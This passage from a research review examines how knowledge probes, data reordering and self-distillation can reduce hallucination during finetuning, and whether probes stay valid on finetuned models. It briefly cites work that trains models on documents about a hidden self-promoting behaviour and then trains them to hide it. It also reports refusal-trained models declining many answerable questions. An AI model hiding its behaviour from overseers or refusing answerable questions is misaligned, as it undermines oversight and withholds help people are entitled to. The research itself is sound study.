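When the probe is wrong, cutting a claim also does less harm than replacing the answer with "I don't know", because the rest of the response survives. In the example with 10,000 questions, the model could answer 1,920 of the 4,440 relabelled questions, so 43% of the refusals it would learn from would be unjustified. When Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling, they used SliCK's labels, which contain far fewer such errors.

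Even with careful labels, a model trained to refuse can also decline questions that have answers. Becker and colleagues tested their models on RefuNQ, a question set in which half the questions are unanswerable because they contain an invented concept. The Recall Rewrite model declined 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% for the model trained on the original responses. But its precision was lower, and from the reported figures it must also have declined about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for the other model. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since a small model won't know every answer. Still, a noisy probe would be a poor basis for writing refusals into the training data.

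Another option is to keep every example but change its weight. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that estimates how well the model knows each example and uses the estimate to guide finetuning, with a special token to express uncertainty about unknown examples. It also cites Ghosal and colleagues, who found that keeping only the examples a pretrained model was estimated to know improved performance. Weighting would suit a probe with overlapping scores, because a MaybeKnown example with a middling score would lose some influence instead of being removed. But weighting would save compute only if the weights came from a probe, and that remains untested.

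### Adding known examples at the end of training

Dang and colleagues' method, KnownPatch, changes the order of the data instead of removing any. They started with the worst case, a training set of only unknown facts, and added enough known facts at the end to make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. For comparison, they trained another model on the same mixture in random order, so any difference must come from the order.

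With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy on questions about known people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and on real questions from Wikidata it was slightly higher. The shuffled mixture did worse on both. Even 5% at the end gave much better results than the same 5% scattered through training. The benefit extended to kinds of fact that the patch didn't contain, so it didn't come only from repeating facts the model was about to forget. Dang and colleagues attribute the benefit to restored attention to the names in the questions.

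A mediocre probe could be more useful for choosing this patch than for deleting examples, because choosing the patch only requires the probe to find some examples that are almost certainly known. If the scores of the probe in the worked example follow bell curves, a developer could set a cut-off that admits the most familiar-looking 20% of the Known examples. The patch would then contain 1,280 Known examples and about 105 Unknown ones, making it 92% Known. The developer would delete nothing and could ignore the middle of the score range, where the probe makes most of its errors.

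However, the probe's safest choices would mostly be HighlyKnown examples, and the experiments used patches without any unknown facts. The experiments also began with only unknown facts, whereas the model already knows about four in five claims in a dataset like OASST1. Reordering such data may achieve much less. A developer can easily test this by finetuning on the same examples in two separate runs, one with the examples shuffled and one with the most familiar ones last.

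Dang and colleagues also tried to protect attention directly by penalising any change in the attention layers' output during training. This reduced hallucination on the affected kind of question and on the Wikidata questions. But when they applied the same penalty to a model trained only on known facts, its accuracy fell by 3.67%. Training on known facts normally strengthens attention to names, and the penalty prevented that too.

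### Limiting forgetting without filtering

Kaplan and colleagues changed the training procedure rather than the data. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts.

One remedy is to train only the attention layers and freeze everything else, including the MLPs. Another is self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on the known questions and saved a copy of it as a "teacher". They then trained on all the data with an extra term in the loss:

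loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (difference between the model's and the teacher's token probabilities)

The extra term lets the model learn new answers but discourages other changes in its output. In the table, training only on known questions represents a perfect filter.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, all data | 94.6% | 78.0% |
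| All parameters, known questions only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only, all data | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, all data | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | about 91% |

Training only the attention layers came within three points of the perfect filter, without any labels for the training data. An imperfect probe could easily do worse. Self-distillation was nearly as good and also taught the model the new facts, which no filter can do. But the teacher in this experiment needed a set of known questions, so this method still requires some labelling. A probe could help choose those questions, much as it could choose a patch.

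Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca. Ordinary finetuning lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. A judge model preferred the ordinary model's answers to a reference 50.5% of the time, compared with 52.3% for self-distillation and 47.2% for attention-only training. Freezing the other layers therefore made the answers slightly worse.

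Kaplan and colleagues' explanation suggests another way to choose data. They taught the model invented place names and measured how many real places it got wrong afterwards. With a million new facts, names that looked like real cities caused a drop of 39 points, while random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" caused at most 4. In their simplified model of memory, the effect of learning one new fact on a stored one is

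effect = learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_stored)

where k is the hidden representation of a subject. Teaching the model that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. At 10,000 facts, the drop grew from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the average similarity to real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.71.

This similarity exists before finetuning, so a screen could measure it with a forward pass and first remove the unknown examples most likely to disturb stored facts. Nobody appears to have tried this, and similarity may vary much less in ordinary data, where nearly all names look like typical names.

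*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that needs no labelled facts. The method finetunes a model on medical exam questions while keeping its predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text close to those of the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary finetuning lowered exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while this method lowered it only to 51.6%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the method recovered almost none of the lost accuracy on the same test (23.7%, compared with 23.3% after ordinary finetuning).

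They also examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the finetuned model had apparently got wrong. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the answer, and showing the model four solved questions recovered 90% of the answers. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't always mean more hallucination. This matters less for Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, where the training and test questions had the same format, but it could matter more for the Alpaca experiment, where the model was trained on long responses and tested on short factual questions. Future tests of probe-based filters should check wrong answers by hand or with a judge model before counting them as hallucinations.

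Methods that limit forgetting may also fail to reduce another kind of hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model knew at the start, so their results don't show how it responds to questions about unfamiliar people. Becker and colleagues tested this with biography prompts and found that the share of unknown claims in the training data had a large effect on how often the model declined to answer. Training only the attention layers on unknown claims could preserve the model's old knowledge and still teach it to write confident biographies of unfamiliar people.

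## Does a probe stay valid as finetuning proceeds?

A developer who screens a dataset once, before training begins, only needs a probe that works on the base model. Changes to the weights during training matter when the developer wants to use the probe on the model after those changes.

A developer who finetunes in stages may want to rescreen the data between stages, because the model has learned some facts by then and may no longer recall others. The developer may also want to order the data during training by what the model currently knows. Someone who has only a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a base model may want to apply it to the chat model made from that base model. KnownPatch, which puts known facts last, depends less on the probe staying valid. Dang and colleagues decided before finetuning started which facts were known, so a developer could choose the facts to put last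 from scores computed once on the base model.

A frozen probe, fitted before finetuning and applied unchanged to later checkpoints, would avoid relabelling questions at each checkpoint. Labelling 5,000 trivia questions with SliCK at each of ten checkpoints would take about 117.5 million tokens, half as many as using SliCK to label a dataset of 100,000 examples directly.

### Why an old probe can go wrong

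Training can move the hidden states without changing what the model can answer. If it shifts a hidden state h by Δh, the probe's score becomes

w · (h + Δh) + b = old score + w · Δh

A change Δh in an example's hidden state affects the probe's score only through its component along the probe's weights w. If w · Δh is the same nonzero value for every example, all the scores shift by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but the old cut-off is wrong. If it differs between examples, the ranking can change too.

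Kaplan and colleagues measured such movement in Qwen 2.5 1.5B while they taught it invented places. They took the hidden state at the last token of real place names that were not in the training data, in a middle layer, and computed

drift = 1 − cos(hidden state before finetuning, hidden state now)

Drift rose to about 0.05 (an angle of about 18°) within the first epoch, whatever the new names looked like. It stayed there for random identifiers but rose to about 0.11 (about 27°) for names that resembled real places. The researchers attribute the first 0.05 to learning the question format and the rest to interference between similar names. They didn't test a knowledge probe on the changed states, so we don't know how much of the drift would affect its scores. But most finetuning teaches a format, so a cut-off set before finetuning could be wrong after a single epoch.

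Finetuning can also change what the model knows. PaLM 2 didn't know that Benedict is in Hubbard County, but once it has learned this, the old Unknown label is wrong, and so is any probe score saved before training. A frozen probe applied to the new hidden state may still be right if facts learned in finetuning produce the same kind of signal there as facts learned in pretraining.

Finally, the model may keep a fact but stop producing it. Dang and colleagues found that attention to names weakens during finetuning, which suggests how this could happen. The hidden state at the name could stay intact while later tokens take less information from it. A probe that reads that state would then give the same score as before.

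### What happened to KEEN's scores

Gottesman and Geva tested KEEN, their probe for how much a model knows about an entity, on finetuned models without retraining the probe. They finetuned LLaMA2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities, running 100 epochs each time and using LoRA to train less than 0.5% of the parameters. They then applied the original model's probe to the entity in the finetuning data and to 256 others.

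For the trained entities, accuracy on questions rose by an average of 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. The probe therefore responds to knowledge gained in finetuning, at least on average. The close match is a little surprising, though, because KEEN's scores normally cover a narrower range than accuracy does. For a well-calibrated probe with a correlation of 0.64, as KEEN had on this model, an accuracy gain of 0.16 should raise the score by only

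0.64² × 0.16 = 0.07

One explanation is that the paragraphs taught the model facts that the five or so test questions didn't cover. Another is that the probe responds partly to how often the model has seen a name, which 100 epochs of text about one entity would increase greatly. Training on paragraphs that repeat the name but contain no facts about it would help separate these explanations.

For the other entities, average accuracy fell while the KEEN scores stayed roughly constant. Gottesman and Geva examined this with 85 entities from the model finetuned on the article about Adil Shamoo. The table gives the averages and the results for four of the entities. The last two columns show accuracy after two kinds of patching, explained below.

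| Entity | Accuracy, before → after | KEEN score, before → after | Patching the name | Patching the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 85 | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| *The Deep* | 0.71 → 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| *Reds* | 0.86 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| John, King of England | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *Recovery* | 0.17 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

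Gottesman and Geva picked these entities because their accuracy had fallen and their scores had not. The averages therefore show that this mismatch can happen, but not how often it happens or how large it typically is.

### Did the probe miss the damage?

If a screen is supposed to flag what the current model can't answer, the probe failed on these entities. The model's accuracy on them fell by half, which should have lowered a well-calibrated probe's average score by about 0.11, but the average score rose by 0.03. A developer who rescreened the data with this probe would conclude that the model still knew these entities as well as before.

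Gottesman and Geva argue that the probe correctly tracked knowledge that the model still had but no longer expressed. They tested this with patching, which copies hidden states from one place to another. In one experiment, they gave the finetuned model a question, copied the hidden states for the name of the entity in the question from layers 20 to 23, and inserted them at layer 30 of the same model, bypassing most of the later layers. In the other, they copied the hidden states for the whole question from the finetuned model into layer 30 of the original model. Both brought average accuracy back to within 0.03 of its level before finetuning. The middle layers of the finetuned model had therefore kept much of the information, but the later layers were failing to turn it into answers.

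The recovery is probably less complete than it looks. Gottesman and Geva tried four source layers for each question and counted it as correct if any of them gave the right answer, so patching had four attempts per question and ordinary answering had one. For *Recovery*, patching produced far more correct answers than the original model had given. Applying the same four patches to the original model would show how many correct answers come from the extra attempts alone, but neither experiment included this control. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, but it is less certain that nearly all of it did.

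Kaplan and colleagues also accept that some errors after finetuning may reflect failed recall rather than lost facts. If so, how much the probe's mistake matters depends on how the developer uses its score. By SliCK's definition, a fact the model has stopped producing is Unknown, but training on it again may restore the old answer. KnownPatch may work partly this way, since it trains on facts the model had learned before finetuning. A screen that let such examples through might do no harm. But using the same score to decide whether the finetuned model should answer a user's question would allow many wrong answers.

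### Probes moved from base models to chat models

A probe can stay valid even after larger changes to a model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and a distilled reasoning model made by finetuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

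The probes had to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a prompt about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. The table compares the AUROC of the frozen probe with that of a probe refitted to each successor.

| Base model | On the base | Distilled: frozen / refitted | Instruction-tuned: frozen / refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.872 / 0.899 |
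| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.931 | 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.902 / 0.923 | 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.941 / 0.957 | 0.937 / 0.947 |

The frozen probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. Refitting them raised AUROC by between 0.006 and 0.034. A developer who compared a frozen probe only with its old AUROC would miss this gain, because the successors' hidden states separate the two kinds of prompt slightly better than the base models' do.

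The probes survived even though training had turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. If such a rotation by an angle θ were the only problem, and the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between them. We can use this to estimate the effect on a weaker probe, such as one for answer confidence with an AUROC of 0.80:

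new AUROC = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(0.80))

Here Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. A rotation of 30° would lower the AUROC to 0.77, and a rotation of 60° to 0.66. On the distilled models, Tsatsos found that the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUROC, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

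Cut-offs transferred less well. On a separate set of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Their AUROC for separating these prompts from truly toxic counterparts changed by at most 0.042. A developer who kept the old cut-off would therefore get many more false alarms, even though the probe ranks prompts about as well as before.

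Unlike knowledge, harmfulness is a property of the prompt. A request to kill someone remains harmful whatever the model learns, so the labels stay the same across all three models. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe still works when the hidden states shift, but not whether it stays accurate when the model's knowledge changes. The probes may also transfer partly because they respond to the prompts' wording, which is the same for every model. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.03 to 0.20 on the separate prompts, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on the original prompts. A knowledge probe that mainly responds to how famous a subject is could transfer just as easily, without tracking what the new model can recall.

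Reinforcement learning may disturb probes much less than distillation does. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos compared activations on the same prompt before and after training. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9998 for the reinforcement-learning checkpoints available for these base models, and 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The check covered only those checkpoints, so a longer reinforcement-learning run might change the activations more.

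### Which internal signals persist

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied stored facts more directly in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with supervised and fully instruction-tuned versions of each. To locate the facts, they gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced one hidden state with the matching one from a true statement about Paris. If the model then labelled the false statement true, the replaced state's position carried relevant information.

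The maps of these positions were almost identical before and after training, with correlations of 0.98 or higher for the Llama models on all seven sets of statements, including one from the finetuning data. Du and colleagues also inserted hidden states from the base model into the finetuned one, which almost always worked, while inserting the finetuned model's states into the base model often failed. They conclude that the finetuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

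This is encouraging for facts that the base model already knew. A frozen probe may do worse on facts learned in finetuning, if the new representations differ from those it was fitted to. The maps also average over many statements, so they don't show whether the model kept any particular fact.

The direction that separates true from false statements was similar in the base and finetuned models, but the direction for refusing harmful requests differed and transferred poorly from the base model. This could matter for a probe applied just before the answer, where a chat model's activations may also reflect a coming refusal. A probe applied at an entity's name should be less affected, though Du and colleagues didn't test either kind of probe.

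Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested something closer to entity familiarity. They fitted probes to true and false statements, then trained chat models with LoRA on unrelated synthetic documents that describe a hidden behaviour, such as self-promotion, and mention invented organisations. They then used the frozen probes to separate statements that real things exist from statements that fictional or made-up things exist. The table gives AUROC, averaged over four behaviours.

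| Checkpoint | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After the synthetic documents | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| After further training to hide the behaviour | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The same kind of training thus badly damaged the probe's ranking in one model and hardly affected it in the other. In Qwen, further training reversed about half of the damage, so a probe doesn't necessarily get steadily worse as training continues.

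The fall in Qwen may reflect a change in the model rather than a failure of the probe, because the model's own answers had changed too. It now gave Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. If the model had come to treat fictional companies as real, a good probe of its internal state should separate them less well from real ones.

Even in Llama, the gap between the average probabilities linear probes gave to real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. A fixed cut-off could therefore become unreliable even though the ranking of entities is preserved.

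Finetuning on the same documents can also have quite different effects on a probe, depending on how the weights change. When Nutter and colleagues trained the same kind of LoRA update on the base model and then added it to the chat model, the frozen probe reached 0.75 for Qwen instead of 0.65.

### SAE latents in the chat version

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents for known and unknown entities in base models, using SAEs trained on those models. They then tested whether the same latents affect the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added the latent's direction d to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

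new hidden state = hidden state + α × d

Adding the unknown-entity latent made the chat model decline to answer almost every question, for all four types of entity. Adding the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced them much more. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to the new behavior of declining to answer.

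The steering result doesn't show how accurately the latent would detect unknown entities in the chat model, because a latent could steer refusals strongly and still activate on the wrong names. Steering uses the latent's direction, while detection uses its encoder weights and threshold, which the experiment doesn't test. The added vector was also about twice as long as the hidden state, far larger than an ordinary shift caused by finetuning.

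In other studies, a base model's SAE could usually reconstruct the hidden states of a finetuned model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs from base Gemma 2 9B raised the chat model's loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself. For Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that replacing activations with a base SAE's reconstruction added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a base SAE preserved 98.85% of the performance of a Mistral 7B chat model, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on that model. But the base SAE for Gemma 1 2B reconstructed its chat model's activations poorly.

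Good average reconstruction is weak evidence that a rare latent still works. The unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.5% of ordinary tokens, so it could fail completely with little effect on the average. It is also sensitive to small shifts, because a value just above its threshold becomes zero if finetuning moves it just below. A linear probe's score would fall only slightly in the same situation and could still rank the example correctly.

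*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that individual latents often change during finetuning. The paper compares base and chat versions of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. According to Tsatsos's summary, the base SAEs reconstructed the chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and the latents remained relevant but fired in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues recommend monitoring how existing features drift instead of only searching for new ones.

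An SAE may also leave out part of what finetuning adds. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* describes detectors for whether a document was in a Pythia model's finetuning data. The detectors worked less well on SAE reconstructions than on the full activations, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct. Recognising a training document differs from knowing a fact, but the result is a reason to compare a base SAE's latents with a linear probe on the full hidden states before rescreening data with the latents.

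Researchers already apply SAEs trained on a base model to later versions of that model. For instance, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o to study post-trained versions. A developer would have to recheck the latent before using it for screening, on entities labelled by questioning the chat model.

### The missing checkpoint test

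None of these experiments questions a model repeatedly during finetuning and compares a frozen knowledge probe with one refitted to the new labels. Such a test wouldn't need much labelling. A researcher could choose 1,000 questions, use half to fit probes and half to test them, and label all of them with SliCK at five checkpoints. This would take

5 × 1,000 × 2,350 = 11.75 million tokens

which is the same as labelling 5,000 questions once. The frozen probe should use the same 500 fitting questions as the refitted ones, with labels from the base model. Otherwise the difference could come from the amount of fitting data.

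The checkpoints should include the base model, the end of the first epoch, the best stopping point and convergence. Because models learn unknown facts late, the first few checkpoints would mainly show changes caused by the new format, while later ones would also show changes in knowledge. For chat models, the researcher should run the probe on both plain text and chat-formatted text, since Tsatsos used only plain text.

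A second finetuning run on known facts alone would make the results easier to interpret, because it should leave the model's other knowledge stable. If the frozen probe gets worse in that run too, the cause is probably a shift in the hidden states. If it gets worse only when the data contains unknown facts, the cause is more likely interference or changes in the model's knowledge.

The test questions should include some that the model trains on, to check whether the probe's score rises when the model learns a fact, and some that it doesn't train on, to check whether the score falls when the model stops producing one.

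AUROC over all the questions isn't enough, because most labels won't change. Suppose a base model knows 6,400 of 10,000 facts, and a frozen probe separates them from the unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.80. Finetuning then makes the model unable to produce a random 640 of the known facts, but their scores don't change at all. Of the 4,240 facts that are now Unknown, the probe still ranks the original 3,600 as well as before and the other 640 no better than chance:

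(3,600 × 0.80 + 640 × 0.50) ÷ 4,240 = 0.75

The AUROC falls by only 0.05 even though the probe has missed every change. The researcher should therefore also measure how well the *change* in score separates facts the model has stopped producing from those it still produces. In this example, that AUROC would be 0.50.

The comparison with a refitted probe then suggests what to do:

| Frozen probe on the new labels | Refitted probe | Likely cause | Remedy |
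|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, old cut-off works | No better | Little relevant change | Keep the probe |
| Ranks well, old cut-off fails | No better | A shift shared by most examples | Set a new cut-off |
| Ranks poorly | Ranks well | The useful direction has changed | Refit the probe |
| Ranks poorly | Ranks poorly | The chosen token or layer no longer shows what the model can answer | Try other positions, the target loss or questioning |

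The last case can arise when the model still stores a fact but fails to produce it. The researcher could check for this by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did. If the model completes the passage correctly but can't answer the question under any of SliCK's prompts, the fact is still stored. If it fails both tests but passed both before finetuning, the fact has probably been lost or overwritten.
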